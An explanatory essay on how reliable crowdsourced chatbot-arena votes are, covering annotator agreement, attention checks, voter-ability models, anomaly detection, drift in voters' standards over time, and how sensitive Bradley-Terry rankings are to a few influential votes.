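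| Models compared | Thesis | Organization | Reasoning | Perspectives | Writing style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | −0.12 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The paper apparently prints these figures multiplied by 100, since kappa can't exceed 1. The average kappa is 0.06, barely above chance. A filter that removed people for disagreeing with others would have removed these students, even though they were about as careful as annotators get.

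The study was small, and the researchers chose questions on which they expected people to differ. Arena prompts also include programming tasks and questions of fact, where careful people agree more often. Agreement can therefore be as low as 0.06 on one kind of prompt, but that figure shouldn't be read as typical of arena votes.

Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes aren't noise, because if people split evenly over two plans for improving schools, the split correctly shows that neither model is better at this sort of question. I think this is right for rankings but not for individual labels, each of which still names one of two equally good answers as the winner. They add that such votes become a problem even for rankings when open-ended prompts dominate and hide real differences between models in areas such as programming.

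The review in *SciArena* mentioned earlier comes closest to counting the two kinds of vote. Three authors each reviewed 50 votes, and of the 150 they judged about 9% wrong and about 17% defensible either way. If arenas for everyday questions are similar, arbitrary votes may be more common than plainly bad ones. The experts recruited for *SciArena*'s first phase also judged some battles twice, and their preferences were stable over time. The same test on anonymous visitors would be more informative, because they have less reason to be careful.

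### Reading times and attention checks

Careless voters should also be faster. Surge AI claims that voters skim for two seconds, but it gives no timing data. In LMSYS's January 2024 data, the average answer was 269 tokens, so a pair came to about 400 words. Most people would need around a minute and a half to read that, and would read only about eight words in two seconds.

Arena hasn't published the distribution of reading times on its site, and apparently no one else has either. The log of 1.8 million battles includes a time for each battle, but not how long the voter spent reading, so we can't say how common two-second votes are. Some of them would be sound, since a voter can see in a moment that one model has refused to answer.

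Huang and colleagues checked reading times in their small arena in October 2026. They counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers, and they dropped every vote from browsers whose votes mostly failed this test. They also included attention checks, battles in which one answer was off-topic.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in ordinary battles | 1,685 | 1,444 |
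| Votes kept | 1,291 (77%) | 1,319 (91%) |
| Attention checks passed | 100 of 102 | 161 of 167 |

The share of votes removed fell from 23% to 9% between two rounds held within weeks of each other, with the same interface and checks. Neither figure is an estimate of carelessness, because the filter removes fast readers along with people who didn't read, and keeps votes from people who left the page open while doing something else. The researchers also removed some votes that were noisy in other ways.

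The attention checks are easier to interpret. Someone who picks answers at random will pass about half the checks, so 8 failures in 269 checks suggest that about 6% of the votes were random, with a plausible range of 3% to 12%. If the filter had already removed the least attentive voters, the share among all visitors would be higher. Many of the first-round voters were attending a conference on language models and may have been more careful than the public.

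A voter can pass such a check without reading much. They may see in a few seconds that an answer about pasta doesn't belong under a question about buses, but still not read far enough to notice a wrong date. The checks can therefore rule out that many voters in that arena click without looking at the answers, but many could still be skimming.

Fast annotators can also be careful. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared pairs of stories of about 500 words each and rated them on six aspects. Their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The researchers kept one unusually fast annotator because this person was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because excluding them changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

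The first two reasons are good, but the third is weak because a small effect on the average doesn't show that a particular person was paying attention. If five annotators preferred one model's stories 60% of the time and a sixth flipped coins, leaving out the sixth would also change the overall rate by less than two points.

### Giving each voter an ability score

Another approach is to estimate each voter's reliability from the votes themselves. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, added one number per voter to the Bradley-Terry formula:

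$$P(i \text{ beats } j \mid \text{voter } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (R_i - R_j)}}$$

$R_i$ and $R_j$ are the models' scores, and $\theta_k$ is the voter's ability. If $\theta_k$ is large, voter $k$ nearly always picks the higher-ranked model. If it is zero, she is equally likely to pick either model, and if it is negative, she tends to pick the lower-ranked one.

The method estimates the scores and abilities together. Reversing the sign of every score and every ability leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the votes alone don't determine which end of the ranking is the top. Liu and colleagues choose the direction by requiring the abilities to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most people vote responsibly.

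A test of the method on the 33k release included only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 people and 4,321 votes. Given a random win and a random loss, the model with voter abilities ranked the win above the loss 75.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% without them. The gain is small, and it is not very certain because the reported margin on each figure is about 0.7 points. Either these 42 people were similarly reliable, or about 100 votes each is too few to show how their reliability differed.

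Liu and colleagues also deliberately corrupted some voters' labels and checked whether the method could find those voters. It gave nearly all of them negative abilities, and it scored 90% to 95% on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

But these simulated voters weren't like real careless ones. In the "random" condition, every vote for A was changed to either a tie or a vote for B, with equal probability. Such a voter is systematically wrong, so we would expect a negative ability. Someone who really votes at random has an ability of zero, and their estimated ability would be above zero about half the time. The simulation is therefore weak evidence of how well the method finds people who click at random.

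Ability here means how closely a person's votes agree with the overall ranking. A careful chemist who prefers a low-ranked model because it is better at chemistry would score low, while someone who always picks the longer answer might score high. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is simplistic and mainly captures consistency with other voters.

The method also can't be used on most visitors. The 42 voters were about 0.3% of the roughly 13,000 internet addresses in the release. In LMSYS's data from January 2024, the average user had cast fewer than three votes, far too few to judge anyone by.

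### Chatbot Arena's test for anomalous users

LMSYS's 2024 paper describes the platform's own attempt to find suspicious voters. For each vote, the test calculates how unusual it is compared with earlier votes on the same two models:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{earlier votes at least as favorable to the second model}}{1 + \text{all earlier votes}}$$

If the second model has won only 10% of the earlier votes, a new vote for it has a $p$ of about 0.1, while a vote for the first model has a $p$ of 1. The test adds up $-2 \ln p$ over the user's votes, so a surprising vote raises the total much more than an expected one. It checks the total at five random points among the user's first 100 votes and flags the user if the total exceeds a threshold. The points are random so that users can't plan around them.

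This test is poorly suited to finding people who vote at random. On an evenly matched pair, a vote for the second model adds about 1.4 to the voter's total and a vote for the first adds nothing, but the threshold for $n$ votes is always above $2n$. Someone who voted only on such pairs would therefore never cross the threshold, however they voted. This weakness is partly unavoidable, because careful voters also split evenly on evenly matched pairs.

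LMSYS tried the test on 25 users it had picked out by hand as anomalous, for example because they had typed "hi" a hundred times, and on 25 normal users with at least 50 votes each. It used two settings. The results at the stricter one were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 25 anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| 25 normal users | 1 | 24 |

The paper describes the method as "reaching 90% true positive and 60-70% true negative rate". The 90% appears to be precision, the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14, or 93%), and the 60-70% appears to be the share of unflagged users who were normal (24 of 36, or 67%). By the usual definitions, the true positive rate is the share of anomalous users who were flagged (13 of 25, or 52%), and the true negative rate is the share of normal users who were not flagged (24 of 25, or 96%).

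The difference matters because half of the users in this trial were anomalous, which can't be true of the site as a whole. If 50 of every 1,000 frequent voters were anomalous, a test with these rates would flag about 26 of them and 38 normal users, so most flagged users would be normal. One false alarm among 25 normal users is too little data to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, but even a low rate produces many false alarms when few users are anomalous.

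LMSYS found that the users its detection missed were those who behaved abnormally only some of the time. Most careless voters are probably also careless only some of the time. A person may read the answers closely when she needs one for work, but vote in other battles after barely reading them.

### When attention is uneven

Uneven attention is the subject of Xing's theory. In this model, voters' choices between two answers depend on three things:

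$$\ell = \eta + \beta \Delta$$

$\Delta$ is how much better the first answer is than the second, as judged by someone who has examined both fully. $\beta$ is how much attention voters give to that difference, and $\eta$ is any bias they have regardless of the difference, such as a habit of picking longer answers. Together these give $\ell$, the logarithm of the odds (log-odds) that voters choose the first answer. A difference in Bradley-Terry scores is also a log-odds, so the standard method in effect treats $\ell$ as a measure of quality.

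If $\eta$ is zero and voters are equally inattentive in every battle, this does little harm. Every gap between models is multiplied by the same number and the ranking stays the same. (Coin flips don't quite fit this description, because they shrink large gaps by a greater percentage than small ones, as the earlier table shows.)

Uneven attention can change the ranking. In Xing's example, model A is better than B and B is better than C, and a majority of voters gets every pair right. But the difference between B and C is easy to see, while A's advantages are hard to notice. With 100 votes on each pair, one version of the example works out like this:

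| Pair | Votes for the better model | Votes for the other |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | 40 |
| A and C | 60 | 40 |
| B and C | 88 | 12 |

B gets 128 votes in total and A gets 120. When every pair has the same number of votes, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by their total wins, so B comes first, about 21 Elo points ahead of A, even though A beats B 60% of the time.

In an arena, models B and C might both explain things in simple terms, so voters can easily see that B explains them better. Model A's answers might be better still but more technical, which makes them hard to compare with either of the others. Only a narrow majority then chooses A, so A gets less credit for beating C than B does.

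In this theory, votes can also split evenly for two reasons. The answers may be close, in which case the votes are arbitrary in the earlier sense and don't harm a ranking. Or voters may miss a difference that matters to them, which produces votes that look exactly the same as in the first case. Xing proves that votes alone can't separate quality, attention and habitual leanings. For any ranking of the models, some combination of leanings would produce the same votes.

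Low attention also means that researchers need more votes to establish which answer is better. When attention is already low, halving it roughly quadruples the number they need. A few careful votes can therefore be more useful than many hurried ones, both for comparing answers and for training models.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in the 55k release. If a single score per model fits the votes, the gaps between models should add up. For example, if A leads B by 50 points and B leads C by 50, A should lead C by 100. Xing excluded ties, which were 31% of the battles, and pairs with few votes, leaving 32 models and 15,001 votes. About 4.2% of the variation in the results didn't add up. Chance alone would typically produce 2.5%, and would produce a mismatch as large as the one observed less than 1% of the time.

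The mismatch is real but small, and uneven attention is only one possible cause. Xing notes that combining different people and different prompts can create the same pattern. Random votes can too. If A leads B by 191 points and B leads C by the same amount, making 20% of votes random cuts each of those leads to 147 points, for a total of 294. But it cuts A's lead over C from 382 points to 263. The estimated mismatch was largest for programming prompts, where checking an answer takes the most effort. That fits uneven attention but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

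The votes alone can't show how many are careless or random, but information about how people cast them could help. Xing proposes recording response times and running experiments that vary how much time and assistance people get. With less effort, Arena could publish how long its voters take and add a few battles with an off-topic answer, which would help show how many people click without reading.

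## Do voters apply the same standard over time?

Even a careful voter's idea of a good answer can change. Someone who asked Chatbot Arena for a cover letter in May 2023 might have been happy with one that simply read well. A year later, after using better models, she might find the same letter bland and vote "both are bad".

A voter can pick a winner just by comparing the two responses on her screen, but to vote "both are bad" she has to judge them against her own standard. That standard can change even when the responses stay the same.

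### Comparing each pair with itself

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, looked for a shift in voters' standards in the log of 1.8 million battles. They kept only battles between models that shouldn't change. Each was either a dated version, such as GPT-4-0613, or a model with fixed public weights. They dropped battles involving names such as "gemini-pro", which can refer to different models from month to month. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, from May 2023 to August 2024.

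The raw share of "both are bad" votes is weak evidence of whether voters' standards changed, because the site kept adding better models. The share was 19.4% of all battles in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, but a typical model from the later month would be expected to score about 78% against one from the earlier month, counting a tie as half a win.

Chen and colleagues therefore used a regression that gives each pair its own baseline and estimates how far the votes on that pair move from it each month. If voters reject both answers 30% of the time for a weak pair and 10% for a strong one, showing the strong pair more often lowers the raw share of rejections but does not change this estimate.

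Because the votes are blind, a model's reputation can't explain a change either. In the study's model of a vote, someone chooses "both are bad" when

$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

where $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two answers as she sees it, and $r$ is the lowest quality she will accept. Suppose she thinks the answers deserve 6 and 5 out of 10. If $r$ is 4, she votes for the first answer. If $r$ has risen to 7, she votes "both are bad", although she still thinks the first answer is better.

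She could also reject both answers because she now notices more of their flaws, which lowers $q_A$ and $q_B$. Chen and colleagues also count this as becoming pickier. The remaining possibility is that the answers really got worse, because of harder prompts or changes to the platform.

### More rejections, but the same preferences

For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a margin of error of about 0.35. The average share was 17.1%.

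A simpler comparison also shows "both are bad" votes becoming more common. Fourteen model pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. For these pairs combined, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and the share also rose within every pair.

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced decisive votes, whose share fell by 1.62 percentage points a month, while the share of ties hardly changed. In the decisive votes from 2024, the model with the higher Bradley-Terry score won 66.5% of the time. This win rate showed no trend and could have changed by at most about two points in either direction over those seven and a half months, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points.

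The stronger model's share of decisive votes was less stable in 2023. It fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and settled only around December. The evidence for stable preferences therefore covers about nine months. It is also an average, so it could conceal changes in opposite directions for different pairs of models.

### Harder prompts, altered models or a new interface?

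Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in many ways to test other explanations. These are some of the results:

| Votes included | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (points) | Average share |
|---|---|---|
| All unchanged pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% |
| All, adjusted for prompt content and conversation | 1.57 | 17.1% |
| Easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 | 14.7% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 | 13.0% |
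| Models with public weights only | 2.12 | 23.2% |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 | 11.9% |
| All, using only changes between interface updates | 1.03 | 17.1% |

People may ask harder questions as they learn what chatbots can do. The log has no prompt text, but it records each prompt's language and length. An AI model had also tagged every prompt for features such as complexity and specialist knowledge. Adjusting for all of these made little difference.

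The tags are crude, however, and two prompts tagged "complex" can differ a lot in difficulty. The measured features explain only about 2% of the variation in votes on the same pair. If unmeasured features were related to the trend in the same way as the measured ones, all features together would have to explain about 23% of the variation to account for the whole rise. That seems like a lot for individual votes, which are noisy, but nobody can check that assumption without the prompts.

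*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* roughly estimates that users reject both answers slightly more readily on prompts that call for long, heavily formatted answers. If the answers were equally good, a shift of one standard deviation toward such prompts would raise a 17% rejection rate to about 19%. That is a big change in what people ask, but it would account for only about five weeks of the observed rise.

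Repeated prompts would be a better test. On prompts marked as very common in the log, the estimated rise was 1.61 points a month, but the margin of error was about 1.9, so the result is compatible with no rise.

A model with fixed weights can still give different answers if the platform changes its instructions or its limit on answer length. This may have happened, since Llama 3 70B's answers grew about 6% longer each month, even after adjustment for prompt length and language, and Claude 3 Opus's got about 3% shorter. Only 8 of the 40 models that Chen and colleagues checked kept a stable answer length. For pairs of those 8 models, the share of rejections was lower on average and rose by less, but the monthly rise was still about a tenth of the average, the same as for all pairs.

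The interface also changed often during the study, with 56 updates to the public code for the battle page, eleven of them major. The share of "both are bad" votes rose or fell by an average of 1.6 percentage points around the major updates, and by the same amount around dates with no major update. The trend also remained when the analysis used only the changes between updates.

On August 7, 2024, a week before the data end, daily traffic rose by almost a third and the rejection rate on unchanged pairs rose by nearly nine points. Voters' standards are unlikely to have risen that much overnight, so different visitors or unusual activity probably contributed. Excluding that last week, the rejection rate still rises by 1.56 points a month overall.

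### Old voters or new ones?

Voters as a group could have become harsher even if no individual did, if enthusiasts came first and sceptics later. To test this, Chen and colleagues followed 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared in the log for at least a month. Within identifiers, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. For votes under the same identifier on the same two models, cast more than a month apart, the estimate was 2.30 points, with a margin of error of about 1.3.

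Later newcomers were also harsher than earlier ones. Among first recorded votes on the same pair, harshness rose by 1.25 points for each later month of arrival. New voters seem to have brought higher standards, perhaps from using newer chatbots elsewhere.

The identifiers come from network addresses, which makes both results less certain. Several students may share a university's address, and an old voter who moves house may look like a new one. Some of the apparent change within a voter could therefore be one person replacing another. Replacement probably doesn't explain all of the change, because the trend within identifiers was steeper than the trend among newcomers. If ordinary newcomers had taken over old addresses, we would expect the two trends to be similar.

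The reason people became pickier is less clear. The models on the site improved at an almost constant rate over these months, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of anything else that grew steadily. Seeing a strong model in one battle didn't make people harsher in the next, which suggests any effect of better models builds up slowly.

The votes also can't show whether people expected more or had become better at spotting flaws. Later labels are more accurate if voters learned to notice invented sources, but if voters just got used to better writing, those labels record a different standard.

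### Correcting for the drift

If votes on all pairs of unchanged models drift by a similar amount, a platform can measure the drift on some pairs and subtract it from the results for others. Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a model's battles in January and 24% in July, against the same opponents. If rejections on other unchanged pairs rose by 8 percentage points over the same months, only 1 point of the 9-point rise is specific to this model's battles.

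Chen and colleagues tested this correction on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated the monthly drift using only pairs that didn't include it. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models had a clear rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. After it, the average trend was 0.19 points a month, although three models still had a clear rise and one had a clear fall.

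This is good evidence that the drift was shared, but it doesn't prove that voters caused it. If everyone had started asking harder questions, rejections would have risen on all the pairs, and the correction would have removed that rise too. The cause may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether a particular model got worse.

The correction needs pairs of models that stay in the arena, so one fixed model isn't enough. Huang and colleagues kept NVIDIA's model in both rounds of their 2026 arena, which gave the two sets of scores a common reference point. But they replaced all ten of its opponents, so no pair appeared in both rounds.

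Chatbot Arena's method of comparing scores over time doesn't solve this problem either. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the platform fixes the score of one old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 and scores the others relative to it. This keeps the scale from drifting, but the score doesn't measure how often voters found Mixtral's answers acceptable.

Chen and colleagues suggest a stricter reference, in which people judge the same saved prompts and answers on different dates. They also propose asking, for every battle, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. With the site's current buttons, a voter who dislikes both answers can report that or report which one she prefers, but not both.

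### What the drift does to labels and scores

On this evidence, "A beats B" keeps its meaning better over time than "both are bad". Someone pooling old and new labels to train a model can reasonably combine decisive votes from January and August 2024 as comparisons. "Both are bad" votes need their dates, because voters in January would have accepted many of the answers that voters rejected in August. Relabelling every winning answer as "good" would create the same problem, since a winner from 2023 may have met only the standards of 2023.

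The drift can also affect Bradley-Terry scores, even if voters' preferences between two models stay the same. The platform's original ranking code counted "both are bad" as half a win for each side, so more rejections bring the two scores closer together. For example, the stronger model might keep winning 66.5% of decisive votes while the share of votes that are decisive falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it did in 2024. The stronger model's total, counting half-wins, would then fall from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead would shrink from 82 Elo points to 65.

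Leaving out votes that aren't decisive would avoid this. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, give another reason to do so. They tested four rating systems on three sets of arena battles in which 30% to 40% of the votes were draws. Ignoring draws when updating scores improved the systems' predictions of later results by 0.5% to 3% on average, in relative terms. Draws were 37% more likely than usual on the very easiest prompts, but only slightly more or less likely depending on how close the two models' ratings were. A draw is therefore often a sign of an easy question and only weak evidence that two models are equally good.

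### Since August 2024

The share of "both are bad" votes on English battles fell from 18.8% in the 100k release (summer 2024) to 11.4% in the 140k release (April to July 2025), according to *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025).

The models in the two releases were almost entirely different (only four appear in both, by Caoui's counts), so voters didn't necessarily become more lenient. If standards had kept rising as before, an unchanged pair that started at 18.8% would have reached about 36% by the second period. So either the models improved faster than standards rose, or standards rose more slowly than before. Researchers can't tell which from the releases, and they can't follow the same person for months because the 2025 release identifies voters only within a single session.

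*Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that when voters chose between two versions of one model, their votes were more lopsided than the models' scores implied. The multiplier on the predicted log-odds was 1.37 in the log up to August 2024 and 1.24 in the 2025 release, a difference well within the margin of error. This limited evidence suggests some continuity in how people compare answers, although it doesn't track any unchanged pair of models across the two periods.

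Relative verdicts can still shift when the platform changes what people compare. On the interface that LMArena launched in May 2025, a visitor can vote and then ask a follow-up question, which two new models answer with the earlier winning answer as context. About 30% of votes in the 2025 analysis came after the first vote in a session. Including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini models did better in these later battles when the earlier winning answer had also come from a Gemini model.

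## Do errors cancel when votes are combined into a ranking?

Random mistakes mostly cancel, although they shrink the gaps between models. An error that most voters share doesn't cancel, however many people vote.

Take the earlier example of two equally good models, one of which typically writes answers one standard deviation longer and so wins about 56% of the votes. The 95% margin of error around that figure depends on the number of votes:

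| Votes | Estimated win rate | Includes the true 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46% to 66% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 53% to 59% | No |
| 10,000 | 55% to 57% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 55.9% to 56.1% | No |

The margin of error covers only chance differences between batches of votes, so a bias present in every batch doesn't widen it. Style control can remove length bias, but only because someone thought to measure length.

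A ranking can also mislead when no voter makes a mistake. For example, model A might win 70% of votes from programmers and 45% from everyone else. If programmers cast 40% of an arena's votes, A wins 55% overall. At a company where 5% of the staff are programmers, it would win only 46%. Collecting more votes from the same mix of voters would not close that gap. A skewed mix of prompts can also distort a ranking, as can a developer who tests several private variants and publishes only the best score.

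Published margins may understate even random error, because they usually treat votes as independent, although one visitor may cast many votes with the same habits. In the log of 1.8 million battles, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* reports that results had 1.71 times the variance expected from independent votes. If correlated votes are the cause, the margins should be about 31% wider. In the 140k release, the ratio was only 1.13, which would make them 6% wider. Some of the extra variation may instead come from forcing each model's results into a single score.

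### Deleting the most influential votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes they would have to delete to change which model comes first. (A different team ran the small arena in October 2026.) Huang's team couldn't try every combination, because there are more than 10<sup>194</sup> ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000, according to MIT's *Study* (2026), the university's account of the work.

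One study estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, deleted the votes that did most to keep the leader ahead, and fitted the ranking again. The refit confirms that the order changes, although the method can miss smaller sets of votes that would also change it.

A vote has more influence when its result is more surprising. If the opponents' scores stay fixed, one vote moves a model's score by roughly

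$$\frac{y - p}{\sum p(1-p)}$$

logits. Here $y$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $p$ is the model's predicted chance of winning that battle, and the sum covers all of its battles. When a model has a 95% chance of winning, a loss moves its score 19 times as far as a win.

| Data | Votes or games | Deletions that change first place | Deletions that change the group tied for first |
|---|---|---|---|
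| Chatbot Arena, 55k release | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 (0.15%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.42%) |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 (1.52%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 (0.10%) |
| MT-bench, expert annotators | 3,355 | 92 (2.74%) | 92 (2.74%) |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | – |

The last column uses ranks that allow for margins of error, so several models can share first place. Any model joining or leaving that group counts as a change, which is why Search Arena needs fewer deletions in that column.

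Random deletions had much less effect. When Huang and colleagues deleted 1% of the votes at random, the top model stayed first in all 100 trials on every data set except the 55k release, where it stayed first in 77.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, used a related method and needed five deletions to change first place in the 55k release. For pairs of neighboring models elsewhere in the rankings, making the lower one significantly better took about 13 times as many changes on average as putting it nominally ahead.

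### Bad votes or near ties?

The two deleted Chatbot Arena votes look like mistakes. In both, a preview version of GPT-4 lost to a much weaker model. One user asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred an answer from Vicuna-13B that ended abruptly. Another asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a student's CV, and preferred a list of general AI projects. GPT-5.1 rated GPT-4's answer clearly better both times, though that answer was always shown first. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT that such voters may have misclicked, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

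However, the method tends to select upsets because they move scores the most, and it doesn't take the content of the answers into account. Weaker models do sometimes write the better answer, so an upset isn't necessarily a mistake. We can therefore infer very little from these two votes about how common mistakes are.

Near ties explain most of the ranking's sensitivity to deleting a few votes. For a model with 3,000 decisive votes, where $p$ is its chance of winning each battle and $p(1-p)$ averages 0.2, losing a battle it had an 80% chance of winning lowers its score by about 0.23 Elo points. If deleting two such losses changes first place, the gap was less than half a point. The margin of error on the model's score is about 14 points, so the top two were already effectively tied.

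Huang and colleagues found direct support for this explanation. When they removed every battle involving the second-placed model, leaving the leader with a more distant rival, changing first place took 38 deletions instead of 2. The basketball results also support it, since deleting 17 of nearly 110,000 games changes which team comes first even though nobody misjudged who won those games.

The percentages also make the rankings sound more fragile than they are. Every deleted Chatbot Arena vote involved at least one of the two models that changed places, so votes between the other 62 models only make the percentage smaller. On the November 2026 leaderboard, the average model has about 43,000 votes. By the same rough calculation, a lead of about 4 points would be just statistically significant for such a model, but deleting about 230 upsets would erase it. That is 0.5% of the model's votes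 but only 0.0025% of all votes on the leaderboard.

MT-bench's ranking was much harder to change, which Huang and colleagues attribute to its expert annotators and carefully written questions. Those may be part of the reason, but when an AI judge replaced the experts, changing first place still took 40 deletions out of 2,400 (1.7%), a much larger share than in any of the crowdsourced arenas. MT-bench also compares only six models of very different ability, so it has fewer near ties. Measuring how much the experts contribute would require comparing expert and crowd votes on the same battles.

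The figures for groups tied for first are more worrying, because they already allow for the margin of error. In the 55k release, 29 votes were enough to change that group. When a lead barely exceeds the margin of error, it would be sensible to read the most influential battles before announcing a winner.

### Where one score per model fails

Bradley-Terry scores assume that a model's results against other opponents are enough to predict how it will do against any particular one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* tests this on related models by adding a multiplier to the formula:

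$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = k \, (s_A - s_B)$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the models' scores in logits, and $k$ is 1 for unrelated models. In the log of 1.8 million battles, $k$ was 1.37 for two versions of one model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

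Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B. Their results against opponents they shared imply a win rate of only 60.3%. The gap between them is 105 Elo points based on the direct votes and 73 based on the indirect ones. With that many votes, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

Two Llama models probably answer the same question with a similar layout, tone and content. Voters then compare the few points where the answers differ, and the larger model usually does better on those. When a Llama model is compared with a model from another lab, voters' tastes in layout and tone also matter, which makes the result less predictable. Votes were more lopsided between models that worded their answers more similarly, which fits this explanation.

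Differences between voters could produce the same pattern. If some voters like the Llama family's style and others dislike it, their disagreement makes each Llama model's results against other models less clear-cut but has little effect when two Llama models are compared. Arena votes can't distinguish between the two explanations. The 1.37 figure also excludes ties. Counting each tie as half a win, as the platform does, reduces it to 1.19.

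Correcting for whether models are related hardly changes the leaderboard, because about 89% of the votes compare unrelated models. Scores change by 2.2 Elo points on average and by 8 at most. No two related models in the test swap places.

The correction matters more when a developer wants to know how often a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 votes comparing the two versions directly were enough to estimate that win rate to within 3 percentage points. Estimating it from votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were. This error is also systematic, but it comes from the scoring formula rather than careless voting.

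The scores also depend on which models are in the arena. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that adding a copy of an existing model can change the order of the others. Singh and colleagues had raised a similar concern about removing models. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed one influential model from the 55k release, along with its 6.2% of the votes, 28 other models changed rank, one of them by ten places. Only about 1.5% of all pairs of models swapped order, though, and many of those were probably near ties.

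### When voters want different things

Two very different groups of voters can produce the same ranking. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, A to F. In the first group, 60% of voters rank the models from A to F and 40% rank them from F to A. In the second group, tastes are more mixed. In both groups, each model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60 to 40, so the leaderboard ranks them from A to F.

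Anyone in the mixed group who tries the top three models will find their favorite, but 40% of people in the divided group will have tried only the three models they like least. Both groups produce identical votes in single battles, so collecting more of these votes can't show which group is voting. To tell the groups apart, the arena would need to collect several choices from the same person.

Haghtalab and colleagues also simulated a population from the 140k release, with one group of people for each of 20 kinds of prompt. When tastes within each group were similar, the Bradley-Terry top five left out a model that more than a fifth of the population preferred to all five. But the simulation treats people who ask different things as having different tastes, and the same visitor may ask about both code and poetry.

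Differences among real voters are harder to measure. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked the models separately for each of 115 frequent voters in the 33k release. With Bradley-Terry scores, these personal rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings fail most individuals.

Much of this mismatch may be noise. These voters entered an average of 59 different prompts, which gives about six battles for each of the 20 models. A model that a person would choose 60% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of losing at least four battles out of six. Online Elo scores gave an average correlation of 0.43. Both calculations used the same votes, so the difference must come from how the methods handle so few of them. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings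 would show how much of the mismatch is stable.

*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72% of decisive votes in the 140k release cancel against a vote for the other model in the same pair. This is another sign of disagreement, but votes also cancel among people with identical tastes. If everyone agreed that A gave the better answer on 60% of prompts and B on 40%, 80 of every 100 votes would cancel.

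The choice model in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* gives a more useful estimate, because it separates differences in taste from random variation in votes. Among ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best choice for the average user, but for 53% of users, one of the other nine would have been a better choice. Yet if each user got the model that suited them best, those models would win only 55% of comparisons with Gemini. If we assign a 50% win rate to users who keep Gemini, those who switch would prefer their new model about 59% of the time.

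The top-ranked model may well not be the best choice for most people, but they typically lose only a modest amount by choosing it. Choosing separately for each prompt helps more. When the choice model picked the best of the ten answers for each user and prompt, those answers had a predicted win rate of 65% against Gemini. These predictions are based on votes from 2024 and 2025, and the current leading models may differ from those ten in how evenly they suit people.

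### Reading a gap between two scores

The table below converts score gaps into predicted win rates and shows roughly how many direct battles it takes to tell each rate from an even split.

| Gap in Elo points | Win rate of the higher model | Direct battles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 |
| 50 | 57% | 190 |
| 100 | 64% | 50 |
| 200 | 76% | 14 |

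If the gap between two models' scores is clearly larger than its margin of error, we can conclude that Arena's voters, with their usual mix of prompts, choose the higher-scoring model's answers more often. Those answers may not be more accurate, though, and a particular user may not like that model better.

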